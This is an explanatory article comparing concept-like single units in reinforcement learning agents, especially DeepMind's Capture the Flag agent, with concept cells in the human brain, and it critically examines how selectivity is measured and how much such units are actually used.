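# Concept-like artificial neurons in reinforcement learning agents and concept cells in the human brain

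## Background: artificial units, concept cells and the measurement of selectivity

Some artificial neural networks contain single artificial neurons (also called units, to distinguish them from brain cells) whose activity tracks a high-level fact about the network's situation. The best-known example comes from a program that the AI laboratory DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) reported a unit that was active if and only if the program's teammate held the flag. They likened it to concept cells, neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or place across very different pictures. This comparison's accuracy depends partly on how researchers quantify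 "active if and only if" and partly on how the rest of the network uses the unit's signal.

### How a deep reinforcement learning agent works

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a system that chooses actions in an environment) receives a numerical reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, contrast this with supervised learning, where the trainer supplies the correct answer for every example. A reinforcement learner has to try actions without being given correct answers, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers of units turns the agent's observations into actions.

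Fifteen times a second, the Capture the Flag agent received a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels showing the game from its own position, and selected one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. A recurrent network, which feeds its own earlier activity back in as input, linked the images to the actions. Its hidden state is the list of unit activations that it carries from one time step to the next. An agent needs some form of memory because the current image does not show an opponent who has just run round a corner.

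Every connection between units has a weight. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight, and over about 450,000 games these adjustments produced a strong player. No one gave the network labels for facts such as "my teammate has the flag". Jaderberg and colleagues took those facts from the game engine separately, for their own analysis. But the recurrent network did receive some related information, because its inputs included the agent's reward from the previous step. That reward depended on points the game awards for events including a teammate picking up the flag.

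A unit's activation is the single number it passes on at a given step. The unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Botvinick and colleagues call this number analogous to a spike rate, but the analogy is loose. A biological neuron emits brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes over a period of time. An activation can be negative in many kinds of network, while a firing rate can't. Firing rates also vary between presentations of the same picture. An activation is available at every step without counting, and a researcher can read it exactly for every unit at once.

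### Concept cells and the grandmother cell

A concept cell is a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe that responds to one or a few people, places or things across different pictures of them, and often to their names. The medial temporal lobe comprises the hippocampus, the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring cortex, and people need it to form new memories of events and facts. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) recounts the most famous case, in which a neuron in an epilepsy patient responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The neuron didn't respond to pictures of her standing next to Brad Pitt, but it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

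The idea that such cells might exist is older than the recordings. In the 1960s physiologists knew of cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski reasoned in 1967 that if each stage of vision combines the outputs of the stage before, the last stage should contain cells for whole percepts, such as a familiar face. He called them gnostic units. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT a story about a neurosurgeon who removes the several thousand cells that respond to a patient's mother, and then moves on to grandmother cells. Both men supposed that many cells respond to each percept, but "grandmother cell" came to be used mostly as a joke about the idea that the brain has one cell for each thing a person knows.

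Ten units that are each either on or off can illustrate the difference between local, distributed and sparse codes. In a local code, each unit stands for one item, so ten units can represent ten items and the active unit identifies the item present. In a distributed code, any pattern of activity can stand for an item, so ten units can represent 1,024 items, but no single unit identifies any of them. A sparse code is between these two, with only a small share of the units active for each item. If exactly two of the ten units are active, there are 45 possible items, and knowing one active unit narrows the choice to nine. The Aniston neuron also responded to Kudrow, so it fits a sparse code better than a local one. Recordings cannot prove that a code is strictly local, because no experiment can show a patient every possible item.

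### Measures of selectivity

Suppose a researcher records one unit for 1,000 time steps, and the agent's teammate holds the flag in 100 of them, a base rate of 10 percent. The unit's activation exceeds a threshold chosen by the researcher in 120 steps, and the teammate holds the flag in 80 of those. Four common measures can be calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
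| Threshold accuracy | steps on the correct side of the threshold, out of all steps | 940 of 1,000 = 94% |
| Precision | flag steps, out of all steps above the threshold | 80 of 120 = 67% |
| Hit rate (also recall or sensitivity) | flag steps above the threshold, out of all flag steps | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | other steps above the threshold, out of all other steps | 40 of 900 = 4.4% |

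Threshold accuracy needs the most careful interpretation, because a unit that never crosses the threshold still scores 90 percent if the variable is true in 10 percent of steps, and 98 percent if it is true in 2 percent. Jaderberg and colleagues used this measure to search the hidden state for the single unit and threshold that best predicted a game fact. They called the unit distinctly selective if its accuracy exceeded 97 percent over 100 recorded games. The strictness of this criterion therefore depends on how often each fact is true.

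The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve doesn't require choosing a threshold. Lowering a threshold raises both hits and false alarms, and the curve plots one rate against the other. The area beneath it equals the chance that the unit is more active at a randomly chosen flag step than at a randomly chosen other step, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if a unit's activations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 at three flag steps and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three others, the flag step has the higher activation in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an area of 0.89. The area doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing variables but hides how common false alarms are when a variable is rare. If a variable is true in one step out of 100, then even for a unit with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the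 variable is true at only about 15 percent of the steps above the threshold.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, separate from the network, that a researcher fits to the activations of many units. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Its accuracy is the share of correct classifications on steps held back from the fitting. Suppose two units both carry the same large, irrelevant signal, and the first adds 1 to it whenever the teammate has the flag. Their activations might be 5 and 4 at a step with the flag, and 7 and 7 at a step without it. The first unit is higher at the step without the flag, so a threshold on that unit alone would not reliably detect the flag. But the first minus the second is always 1 with the flag and 0 without, so a probe that subtracts them would classify every held-back step correctly, for an accuracy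 of 100 percent. Jaderberg and colleagues fitted probes for 200 yes-or-no features of the game, but scored them by area under the curve, so their probe figures and single-unit figures are on different scales.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

A dispute about image classifiers showed how far these measures can diverge. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and several groups reported "object detectors" among its hidden units, the ones between input and output. Zhou and colleagues (2015) looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most and called the unit a detector if more than three quarters of them showed the same thing. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied a version of that test alongside other measures, using 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified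 correctly.

For one unit in a late layer, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. A second popular index, which divides the difference between the unit's mean activation inside and outside a category by their sum, was 0.92, meaning the unit was on average about 24 times as active for Monarchs as for everything else. Both measures would make the unit a Monarch detector, but the set contained 1,241 Monarchs, so the 59 amount to a hit rate of about 5 percent, and the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of the Monarch images.

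A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate, and found a large gap of 0.82. They also report that more than 99 percent of the images above that threshold showed something other than a monarch. They confusingly call this share a false-alarm rate, but it is one minus the precision. By their own definition, the false-alarm rate here can't exceed 0.18, because the hit rate is at most 1 and the gap is 0.82. Monarchs make up fewer than two in every 1,000 images, so even a modest false-alarm rate over some 720,000 other images produces far more false alarms than hits.

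The butterfly unit was not unusual. Of 2,239 units examined in the next layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the mean-activation index, but only 14 scored that high on precision. None met the strict local standard, under which every member of a category must activate the unit more than every non-member. Gale and colleagues concluded that such classifiers have no object detectors in their hidden layers. They grant that what counts as an object detector is a matter of terminology, and that the butterfly unit responds to features more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. The result does not necessarily apply to agents. Bowers, a co-author, had earlier reported units that met the strict standard in small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words.

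In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 of these measures by corrupting the concept labels. They either deleted half of a concept's positive labels or added false ones until the number doubled, then checked whether the score fell. Threshold accuracy fell noticeably for only 24 percent of units after the deletions, and the area under the ROC curve fell noticeably for 59 percent after the additions. Most of the failures occurred because the concepts were rare. Five measures passed, including correlation and intersection over union, which is the number of cases where the unit is active and the label is positive, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

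Their toy example shows why a measure needs to penalise both kinds of error. A unit is active for two dogs and a cat in a set of six animal pictures. If a researcher labels it "animal", its precision is perfect and its hit rate is only a half; with the label "dog" the hit rate is perfect and the precision two thirds. Intersection over union reaches 1 only for "pet". (Readers who go back to the original should know that Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall relative to Gale and colleagues.)

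Researchers are still looking for strictly selective units in newer networks. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, on hospital emergency data, treating diagnostic codes as the concepts. A unit associated with only one code would score 1 on their scale. The highest-scoring unit reached 0.73, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells.

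### Decodable, carried by one unit, used

Saying that a network "represents" a fact can mean three things, each of which requires different evidence. The fact may be decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the network's activations. A single unit may carry it, meaning that this unit alone distinguishes moments when the fact is true from moments when it is false. Or the network may use that unit, meaning that changing the unit's activation changes what the network does.

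If one unit carries a variable, the variable is decodable, because a probe can put all its weight on that unit. But a variable can also be decodable when no single unit carries it, as with the pair of units that share an irrelevant signal. Nor does a failed linear probe prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present and whether a weighted sum can read it, since some structure takes a more complex decoder to recover.

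Observation alone can't show whether a network uses the information found in its activations. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could read many task variables from the internal state of a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, yet removing the directions the probes had found had about as much effect as removing random ones. In image networks trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that activations in the last layer held the count in readable form, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. Replacing certain activations in the middle layers did flip the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there.

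One reason for such mismatches is statistical. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that in a finite sample, even a direction the network ignores will correlate slightly with the variable. A probe that exploits these small correlations can score well while finding the wrong direction. The problem also affects single units. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that the information encoded in individual units is not the same as the information the model uses. A unit may encode a fact accurately even though the rest of the network gets that fact from elsewhere.

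These results came from puzzle, counting and language networks, so they suggest a possible problem for reinforcement learning agents but have not shown it in them. Addressing the problem requires intervening on the network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work which argues that an intervention must remove the target information completely and leave unrelated information alone. For a unit that tracks a teammate's flag, that would mean fixing its activation at the wrong value during play, doing the same to randomly chosen units, checking whether other units still carry information about the flag, and comparing how the agent behaves.

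## The Capture the Flag agent and its selective units

The evidence for the teammate-flag unit comes from watching a trained agent play, without changing anything inside it. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues logged the agent's hidden state at every step, took the true situation from the game engine, and looked for units whose activation matched it. A match means more when the agent has to infer a fact from glimpses of other players than when the fact appears on the screen, where it is much easier to track. The work was later published in *Science* as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019).

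### The game and the flag display

The game is a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game from 1999. Each team keeps a flag at its base. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, carries it home and scores a capture by touching their own flag, which must be at its base. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and respawns (reappears) at their own base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base immediately if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but a player from the other team can pick it up again. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

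Under these rules, a player almost always needs to know where both flags are. An agent that brings the enemy flag home can't score while an opponent holds its team's flag. If its teammate already has the enemy flag, there is no flag to collect at the enemy base, and the agent might do better to guard its own base.

The map changes from game to game and can be either a maze of rooms and corridors or open, hilly country. In training, two agents play against two others. Teammates can't communicate outside the game, and often can't see each other directly. Every player can see their team, shield and flag status on the screen, and the agent sees the same screen at low resolution.

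Jaderberg and colleagues don't describe the symbols in this display. The display may identify the player who holds a flag or only mark the flag as taken. The difference is small with two players on each team, because only the agent and its teammate can carry the enemy flag. If someone has taken that flag and the agent doesn't have it, the teammate does. So a unit could track whether the teammate has the flag by combining a symbol in a fixed place on the screen with whether the agent has it. Tracking whether an opponent has taken the agent's flag could be easier still, since the display may show this directly.

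### Two recurrent networks at different speeds

A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole picture, first reduces each image to a list of numbers. The list goes to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. Its units have gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old value to keep and how much new input to let in. A unit can hold a value for many steps when its gates are set to keep it. A unit would need this ability to stay active while the teammate carries the flag somewhere out of sight, unless it relied on the display.

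The agent has two LSTMs. The fast one updates at every step, and the slow one updates every 5 to 20 steps (0.33 to 1.3 seconds). At each step, the fast network's hidden state sets the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the agent draws a list of random numbers. Further layers convert these numbers into an action and an estimate of future reward, called the value function. The slow network predicts the same distribution for the steps until its next update.

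Training then maximises E[R] − D(Q‖P), where E[R] is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Q is the fast network's distribution and P is the slow network's forecast. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q departs from P and is zero when they are identical. The fast network can still depart from the forecast in response to a new image, but the D term penalises each departure, which favours actions that are consistent with each other over a second or so.

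These connections determine how a selective unit could affect the agent's actions. A unit in the fast network influences the current action only through the weights that set the random draw, and later actions through the recurrent connections. A unit in the slow network influences actions through the forecast and through the slow network's input to the fast network. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report the sizes of these weights for the selective units they found, so the reader can't tell from the wiring whether those units have much influence.

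The two LSTMs also share an external memory, a set of slots that the agent can write to and read from. The agent seems to have used it mainly to remember places. On indoor maps, once the agent had discovered the entrances to the two bases, it mostly recalled memories formed at those entrances. The probe study covered the LSTMs' hidden states but not the contents of the slots.

### Thirty agents and thirteen rewards

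Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 of these agents together. For each training game, the program picked one agent at random and then three more, favouring those of similar skill. It also used population based training, which resembles selective breeding. From time to time it compared an agent with another member of the population. If the agent did badly in the comparison, the program replaced its network, rewards and training settings with copies of the other's, sometimes with small random changes.

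The reward came from 13 game events, including tagging, being tagged, and picking up, returning or capturing a flag, with separate flag events for the agent, its teammate and its opponents. Each agent had its own table of weights that converted the events into reward. The network's weights changed in response to this reward and to two side tasks, predicting reward and learning to control changes in the image. Population based training favoured tables that helped a team win. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in *Capture the Flag*, a page on DeepMind's website, that the agents learned from a single signal per match, whether their team had won. That describes the selection among agents better than it describes the learning inside each one.

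The network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so a pulse of reward when a teammate picks up the flag could switch on a unit that then stays on. But if an opponent tags the teammate, the teammate drops the flag, and none of the 13 events covers being tagged this way. A unit that relied on reward alone would stay on after such a drop, at least until the next relevant event, so an accurate unit would also need the display or a view of the scene.

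The trained agents outplayed humans. On maps new to both sides, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. After twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers won only a quarter of their games against a fixed pair of agents.

As a baseline, Jaderberg and colleagues trained a simpler agent by self-play, with copies of the agent filling all four positions in each game. It had a single LSTM and a fixed reward table taken from Quake's own scoring. The table gave 6 points for the agent's own capture and 5 for a teammate's, but nothing when a teammate or an opponent picked up a flag. A population agent with a non-zero weight for a teammate's pickup did receive a reward signal at that moment.

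### What the probes could read

The first analysis tested what information the hidden state contained, whether one unit or many carried it. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, giving 200 variables. The questions include whether the agent is carrying the flag, whether its teammate has been in view lately and whether it is about to enter the enemy base. Twenty frames last 1.3 seconds if a frame is one step of the agent, or a third of a second if it is one frame of the game, since each step spans four game frames.

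For each variable, the researchers fitted a linear probe to 4.5 million steps of play, equivalent to 1,000 full games. They split the data by game into three parts and tested each probe on games it had not been fitted to. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so if one step of a flag carry were in the fitting data and the next in the test data, the probe could succeed by matching near-duplicates. They also balanced the fitting so that rare answers had as much influence as common ones.

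They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve. In detecting when both flags were stray, meaning dropped away from their bases, the population agent's probe scored 91 percent and the self-play baseline's scored 70 percent. This situation is probably rare, since players on both sides must have dropped a flag that nobody has touched since. A probe that scores 91 percent could therefore still produce many false alarms for every correct detection.

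The comparison also included an untrained network with random weights as a control. Even a random network's hidden state depends on the images it has just received, so a probe can read some facts from it although the network has learned nothing. Only the improvement over the random network is evidence of learning. A probe can also score well on questions about the near future without the agent having any representation of a plan. An agent that is a few steps from a doorway and moving towards it will soon be in the next room, and a probe can predict this from the agent's position and direction of movement.

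Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has "knowledge" of a fact if a probe can decode it with sufficient accuracy, but their definition doesn't give a cut-off. The word "knowledge" also suggests more than the test can establish, since a probe shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information.

The researchers also mapped the agent's hidden states with t-SNE, a method that places similar activation patterns near each other on a flat map. They coloured each point by the situation in the game, which combined flag status, whether the agent was respawning, and the type of room it was in. Points of the same colour formed clusters, which shows that the agent's overall activity is similar in similar situations. These clusters could arise from small differences in hundreds of units, so they don't show that any single unit is selective.

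A third display gives a closer view of single units. For each fact, Jaderberg and colleagues took every unit's mean activation when the fact was true and subtracted its mean when the fact was false. The resulting map shows which units respond differently on average, but not how well any one unit separates the two cases. For example, a unit that averages 0.6 with the flag and 0.2 without it may vary so much from step to step that no threshold divides the two cases well.

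### How they picked out single units

To find units that did separate the cases, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded an agent playing 100 games against Bot 3, a scripted opponent of middling skill. Each game had 4,500 steps, for a total of 450,000. For each fact, they then fitted a stump, a decision tree with a single split. A stump consists of one unit, one threshold, and an answer for each side of the threshold, such as "yes" above it and "no" below.

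The fitting procedure compares splits by their Gini impurity. If the fact is true at a share p of the steps in a group, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 if the fact is true at all or none of the steps and 0.5 if it is true at half of them. The procedure chooses the unit and threshold that give the lowest average impurity on the two sides, weighted by the number of steps on each side. If the resulting stump classifies more than 97 percent of the steps correctly, the unit counts as distinctly selective.

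Jaderberg and colleagues mention held-back games for the probes but not for this test. That is probably a minor problem, because a stump chooses only one unit and one threshold, so it is hard to overfit with 100 games of data. A bigger limitation is that the procedure keeps only the best unit for each fact. The second-best unit might be nearly as accurate, or fifty others might carry the same information in weaker form. The test can show that one unit is enough to read the fact, but not that the fact is stored in only one unit. A researcher could check this by deleting the best unit from the data and fitting the stump and the probe again.

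The population agent had four highly selective units. One was active when its teammate held the enemy flag, and another when an opponent held the agent's own flag. On the 2019 web page, Jaderberg and colleagues name the agent's respawning as a third situation. They don't name the fourth in the main text of either account. They also don't say how many facts they put through the procedure, and the finding should be interpreted differently depending on whether they tested four facts or all 200.

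All these facts are simple conditions of the game that last for a while and affect what the agent should do next. Respawning may be the easiest to detect, because a respawning agent can't move and its actions stop having their usual effects. The teammate's possession of the flag is more interesting, since it concerns another player who may be on the far side of the map. Jaderberg and colleagues also used it as their example when they called such units "reminiscent of concept cells". A single unit came to carry this information late in training, after a period in which only a combination of units did.

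The self-play baseline appeared to have only two highly selective units. This comparison is weak evidence about what produces such units, because the two agents differed in their recurrent networks, rewards and training partners. They also differed in skill. A weaker player's teammate probably holds the flag less often, so the same 97 percent threshold is not equally strict for both agents.

### What 97 percent accuracy guarantees

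The criterion allows a unit some misses and false alarms, although the phrase "if and only if" implies that it has none. Suppose a teammate holds the flag in 20 percent of steps, which is 90,000 of the 450,000. A unit with a hit rate of 90 percent is below its threshold in 9,000 of those steps. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it is above the threshold in 3,600 of the other 360,000. That makes 12,600 errors, an accuracy of 97.2 percent, and the unit passes. In a five-minute game, these rates amount to six seconds in which the teammate has the flag and the unit is off, and 2.4 seconds in which the unit is on but the teammate does not have the flag.

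This would still be an impressive unit. The split reduces the average impurity from 0.32 to about 0.05, and someone who could see only the unit's activation would nearly always know whether the teammate had the flag. If the unit reacts a little late, the errors might be concentrated at the start and end of each carry, where they would matter less than errors scattered through the game. We can't tell which pattern occurred from an overall accuracy figure.

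The criterion is much weaker for rare facts, because a stump can pass by always predicting "no", even when its unit carries little information. Suppose a fact is true in 2 percent of steps, or 9,000, and the best unit exceeds its threshold in 20,000 steps, of which 6,000 have the fact true. The split reduces the impurity, so the procedure may well choose it. But the fact is false in most steps on both sides of the threshold, so the stump predicts "no" for all of them and scores 98 percent. The unit then counts as distinctly selective, although the fact is false in 70 percent of the steps in which the unit is active. Balancing the data would prevent this, but Jaderberg and colleagues mention balancing for the probes and not for the stumps.

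The table shows the lowest hit rate a unit needs at each base rate to pass the 97 percent accuracy threshold, assuming it has no false alarms. A unit with some false alarms would need a higher hit rate.

| Share of steps in which the fact is true | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Lowest hit rate that reaches 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 20% | 80% | 85% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% |
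| 5% | 95% | 40% |
| 2% | 98% | none needed |

Jaderberg and colleagues don't state the base rates of the four facts in their text. Their main figure plots each unit's accuracy and the distribution of its activation in different situations. These distributions help readers judge how much the activations overlap, but they don't show how often the situations occur, because each one covers only a single situation.

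Matches without opponents give a rough estimate of how often a teammate carried the flag. In these matches, pairs of trained agents captured an average of 37 flags. If the matches also lasted five minutes, that is one capture about every eight seconds. The carrier has to cross the map each time, so one of the two agents must have been carrying the flag for much of the match, and each agent's teammate was the carrier for perhaps half of that time. Opponents would lower this share in a real game. Still, it seems unlikely that a teammate held the flag as little as 2 percent of the time, so the unit that tracked this probably had to detect most carries to pass.

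The units for the agent's own flag and for respawning are harder to judge. The trained agents won almost every game against Bot 3, so their opponents may rarely have held a flag or tagged them. If either condition held in less than 3 percent of steps, the criterion would impose no real requirement on the corresponding unit. Both units may still be excellent detectors, which could be checked by calculating their hit rates and false-alarm rates from the same recordings.

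### Which parts of the image the units respond to

High accuracy also does not show which cues a unit depends on. Jaderberg and colleagues examined this with saliency analysis, which measures how much a unit's activation would change if a pixel in the current image changed slightly. For each pixel, the method calculates the activation's rate of change with respect to the red, green and blue values, then adds the three rates, ignoring their signs. If the rates are 2, −0.5 and 0, the pixel's saliency is 2.5. A map of these values shows which parts of the image the unit is most sensitive to at that moment.

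They applied the method to the agent's choice of action, its value function and four highly selective units. The value function was sensitive to the flag, other players and parts of the on-screen display, and which objects mattered often depended on the context. So the agent could evidently make some use of the display, even though the image was only 84 by 84 pixels.

Their most informative example shows three images from one situation, all for the unit that tracks whether an opponent is holding a flag. In the first image, the unit was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. Two time steps later, it was sensitive to both opponents. After two more steps, the carrier had been tagged, the flag had returned to base, and the unit's sensitivity had shifted to the on-screen display. If these are the agent's own steps, the sequence lasted about a quarter of a second.

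This sequence is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the unit only detects a symbol in one corner of the screen. The unit also responded to changes in the part of the image where the opponents were. An opponent carrying a flag looks quite different from a symbol that marks the flag as taken, but both convey the same fact. A unit that responds alike to both would have some of the invariance that makes concept cells remarkable.

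However, sensitivity to two cues doesn't establish invariance. The saliency map shows that small changes to the opponent's pixels would alter the activation, but not that either the sight of the carrier or the display alone would be enough to activate the unit. Because the method drops the signs, the map also doesn't show whether those changes would raise or lower the activation.

The method can also understate a cue's importance. The outputs of LSTM units level off at high and low values. When a cue has already pushed a unit close to its limit, small changes to the cue barely affect the unit's output, so the cue's saliency is low even though removing it would switch the unit off. The display may therefore have mattered in the first image as well. The calculation also covers only the current image, so it leaves out whatever the unit retains from earlier images through the network's memory.

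A more direct test would change the cues separately during play. A researcher could cover the display with a neutral patch and check whether the unit still follows the flag, then restore the display and hide the opponents instead. Displaying the wrong flag status while the carrier is visible would show which cue the unit follows when the two conflict. Jaderberg and colleagues report no such experiments, and evidence from one unit in one situation is too little to support a general claim about all four.

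The random maps provide some evidence of invariance. The 100 recorded games had different layouts, so a unit that depended on particular walls or a particular route was unlikely to appear selective for a situation that recurs across games. But the display stays in the same place on every map. Varying the maps therefore can't distinguish a unit that has learned what it means for a teammate to have the flag from one that has learned a symbol on the display and a simple rule for combining it with whether the agent itself has the flag.

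### Missing interventions and counts

Jaderberg and colleagues did not switch off any of the four units or fix their activations during play. In the preprint's "ablation studies", they instead removed parts of the design, such as the slow network, and trained new agents without them. They also discarded some of the finished agents' attempts to tag opponents, to check whether accurate tagging explained the agents' success.

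In the same year, DeepMind (2018) described deleting a neuron from a network to measure its importance, reasoning that losing an important one should badly damage performance. If the teammate-flag unit were deleted, the behaviour to check would be whatever depends on the teammate, such as following a flag carrier or waiting at the enemy base for the flag to reappear.

Jaderberg and colleagues also don't say how many of the 30 agents had a teammate-flag unit. Their count of four is for one kind of agent at the end of training, and they give no range. Even a count across the population would have to be interpreted carefully, because agents copied each other's networks during training. If 25 of the 30 had such a unit, it might have arisen once, in a successful agent, and spread through copying. Repeating the whole training from different random starting weights would show how regularly the unit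 appears, but they report no such repetition for this analysis.

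## Selective units observed in other trained agents

If reinforcement learning tends to produce units like those in the Capture the Flag agent, similar units should appear in agents with other tasks and networks. Researchers have found candidates in agents that play cards, land a simulated spacecraft, move through houses without sight, and compare the lengths of two signals. The strength of this additional evidence depends on how the researchers chose which units to describe, and on whether the same test would also pick out units in an untrained network.

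### Fitting a label to a unit

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) studied small networks that play Blackjack and Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. They started with a unit and looked for a description of the states in which it is active, whereas Jaderberg and colleagues started with a fact about the game and looked for a unit that matched it.

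In both games, the agent receives a short list of numbers instead of an image. In Blackjack, the list contains the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. In Lunar Lander, it contains the craft's position, speed, tilt and rate of turn, and whether each leg is touching the ground. The networks had three layers of 64 units, and Jiang and colleagues labelled units in the second layer.

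The researchers first wrote a vocabulary of yes-or-no conditions by hand. For the lander, they divided each quantity into ranges (six for horizontal position, seven for height) and added a condition for each leg. They sampled 10,000 states and counted a unit as on whenever its activation was above zero. For each unit, a program joins pairs of conditions with "and" or "or", or reverses one with "not", and scores each resulting formula against the unit's activity. It keeps the ten best formulas, combines those again, and stops at a length of five conditions. The highest-scoring formula becomes the unit's label.

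The score is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, which passed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. Suppose a Blackjack unit is on in 1,000 states. The condition "the player has 20" is true in 400 states, and the unit is on in 300 of them. The unit is on or the condition is true in 1,100 states, so the score is 300 divided by 1,100, or 0.27. If the condition becomes "the player has 20 or 19", it is true in 350 more states, and the unit is on in 300 of those. The score then rises to 600 divided by 1,150, or 0.52.

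With this arithmetic, a label can easily gain alternatives joined by "or", even ones that fit the unit rather badly. An alternative raises the score whenever its ratio of new hits to new false alarms is greater than the current score. At a score of 0.27, an alternative helps even if the unit is on in only a quarter of the states it adds, because one hit for every three false alarms is a ratio of 0.33.

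Some of the resulting labels name one thing. Unit 19 of the lander network is on when the left or right leg touches the ground, and both conditions mean that the craft has landed. Unit 50 is harder to name. Its label combines greater height with a position to the right of centre and a moderate leftward speed, and Jiang and colleagues interpret it as handling manoeuvres at high altitude. Unit 41 is on when the craft is within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright and its left leg is off the ground. Jiang and colleagues describe this as attitude control, but a competent pilot keeps the craft nearly upright for most of the descent, so the label may mean little more than that the craft is still in the air.

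An "A or B" label is a better candidate for a concept if A and B call for the same response from the agent and the unit reacts to both with similar strength. The second condition is easy to check, but the score ignores it, since activations of 0.1 and 5 both count as "on". Another useful check is whether the label still fits when the situation changes, for example under stronger gravity. Without such checks, a formula like the one for unit 50 is best understood as a rough description of when the unit responds, written in terms of whichever conditions were in the vocabulary.

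The Blackjack labels are simpler, and a reader can roughly judge each score by comparing it with that of a unit that is on in every state. Such a unit's score equals the share of states in which the label is true. The last column of the table gives this share for opening hands, calculated from the odds of the deal.

| Unit | Label | Match score | Score of a unit that is always on |
|---|---|---|---|
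| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 60 | Player has 20 or 21 without an ace, dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | 0.03 to 0.11, depending on how one brackets the formula |

Unit 6 has one of the highest scores, but a unit that was always active would score almost as high. The sampled states also include later hands, so these comparisons are approximate. Still, the label for unit 6 could be almost uninformative, while units 28 and 13 clearly respond to particular totals.

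Unit 28 is the strongest candidate for a concept-like unit. Blackjack players commonly stop drawing cards at 17, and the unit's connections raise the estimated reward for sticking (0.371) more than for drawing another card (0.157). However, the player's total is one of the three inputs, so the unit only has to respond when that number is greater than 16. Detecting that a teammate had the flag was harder, since no single input to the Capture the Flag agent indicated this.

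Jiang and colleagues checked their labels by changing the inputs. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, with the dealer showing a 9, unit 28's activation fell from 2.04 to −1.03 and the agent drew a card instead of sticking. This confirms that the label predicts the unit's activity in that case, but not that the unit caused the change in action, because changing the total also alters the input to every other unit.

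### Collisions and maps in blind agents

Older work on navigation provides an example of a fact that an agent has to infer. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a target in simulated houses. The agents received the target's coordinates and their own position and heading, but no images or sense of touch. They could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. They reached the target 95 percent of the time in houses they had never visited, and spent most of each journey close to a wall.

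An agent like this can detect a collision only by noticing that it tried to move forward and its position changed less than usual. A linear probe on the 3,072 numbers in the agent's LSTM memory predicted with 98 percent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Wijmans and colleagues then refitted the probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and kept the ten units with the largest weights. Using only these ten units, accuracy was still 96 percent.

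Wijmans and colleagues call the units "collision-detection neurons", but the evidence is for ten units as a group. When they plotted the group's activity in two dimensions, it formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for successful steps forward and two for turns. The group therefore tracks the agent's last action as well as its result, and different units may contribute different parts of that information. Fitting a decision stump to each of the ten units would show whether any of them detects collisions by itself. The paper compares its figures with the 50 percent expected from random guessing, which is too easy a baseline if collisions are rare.

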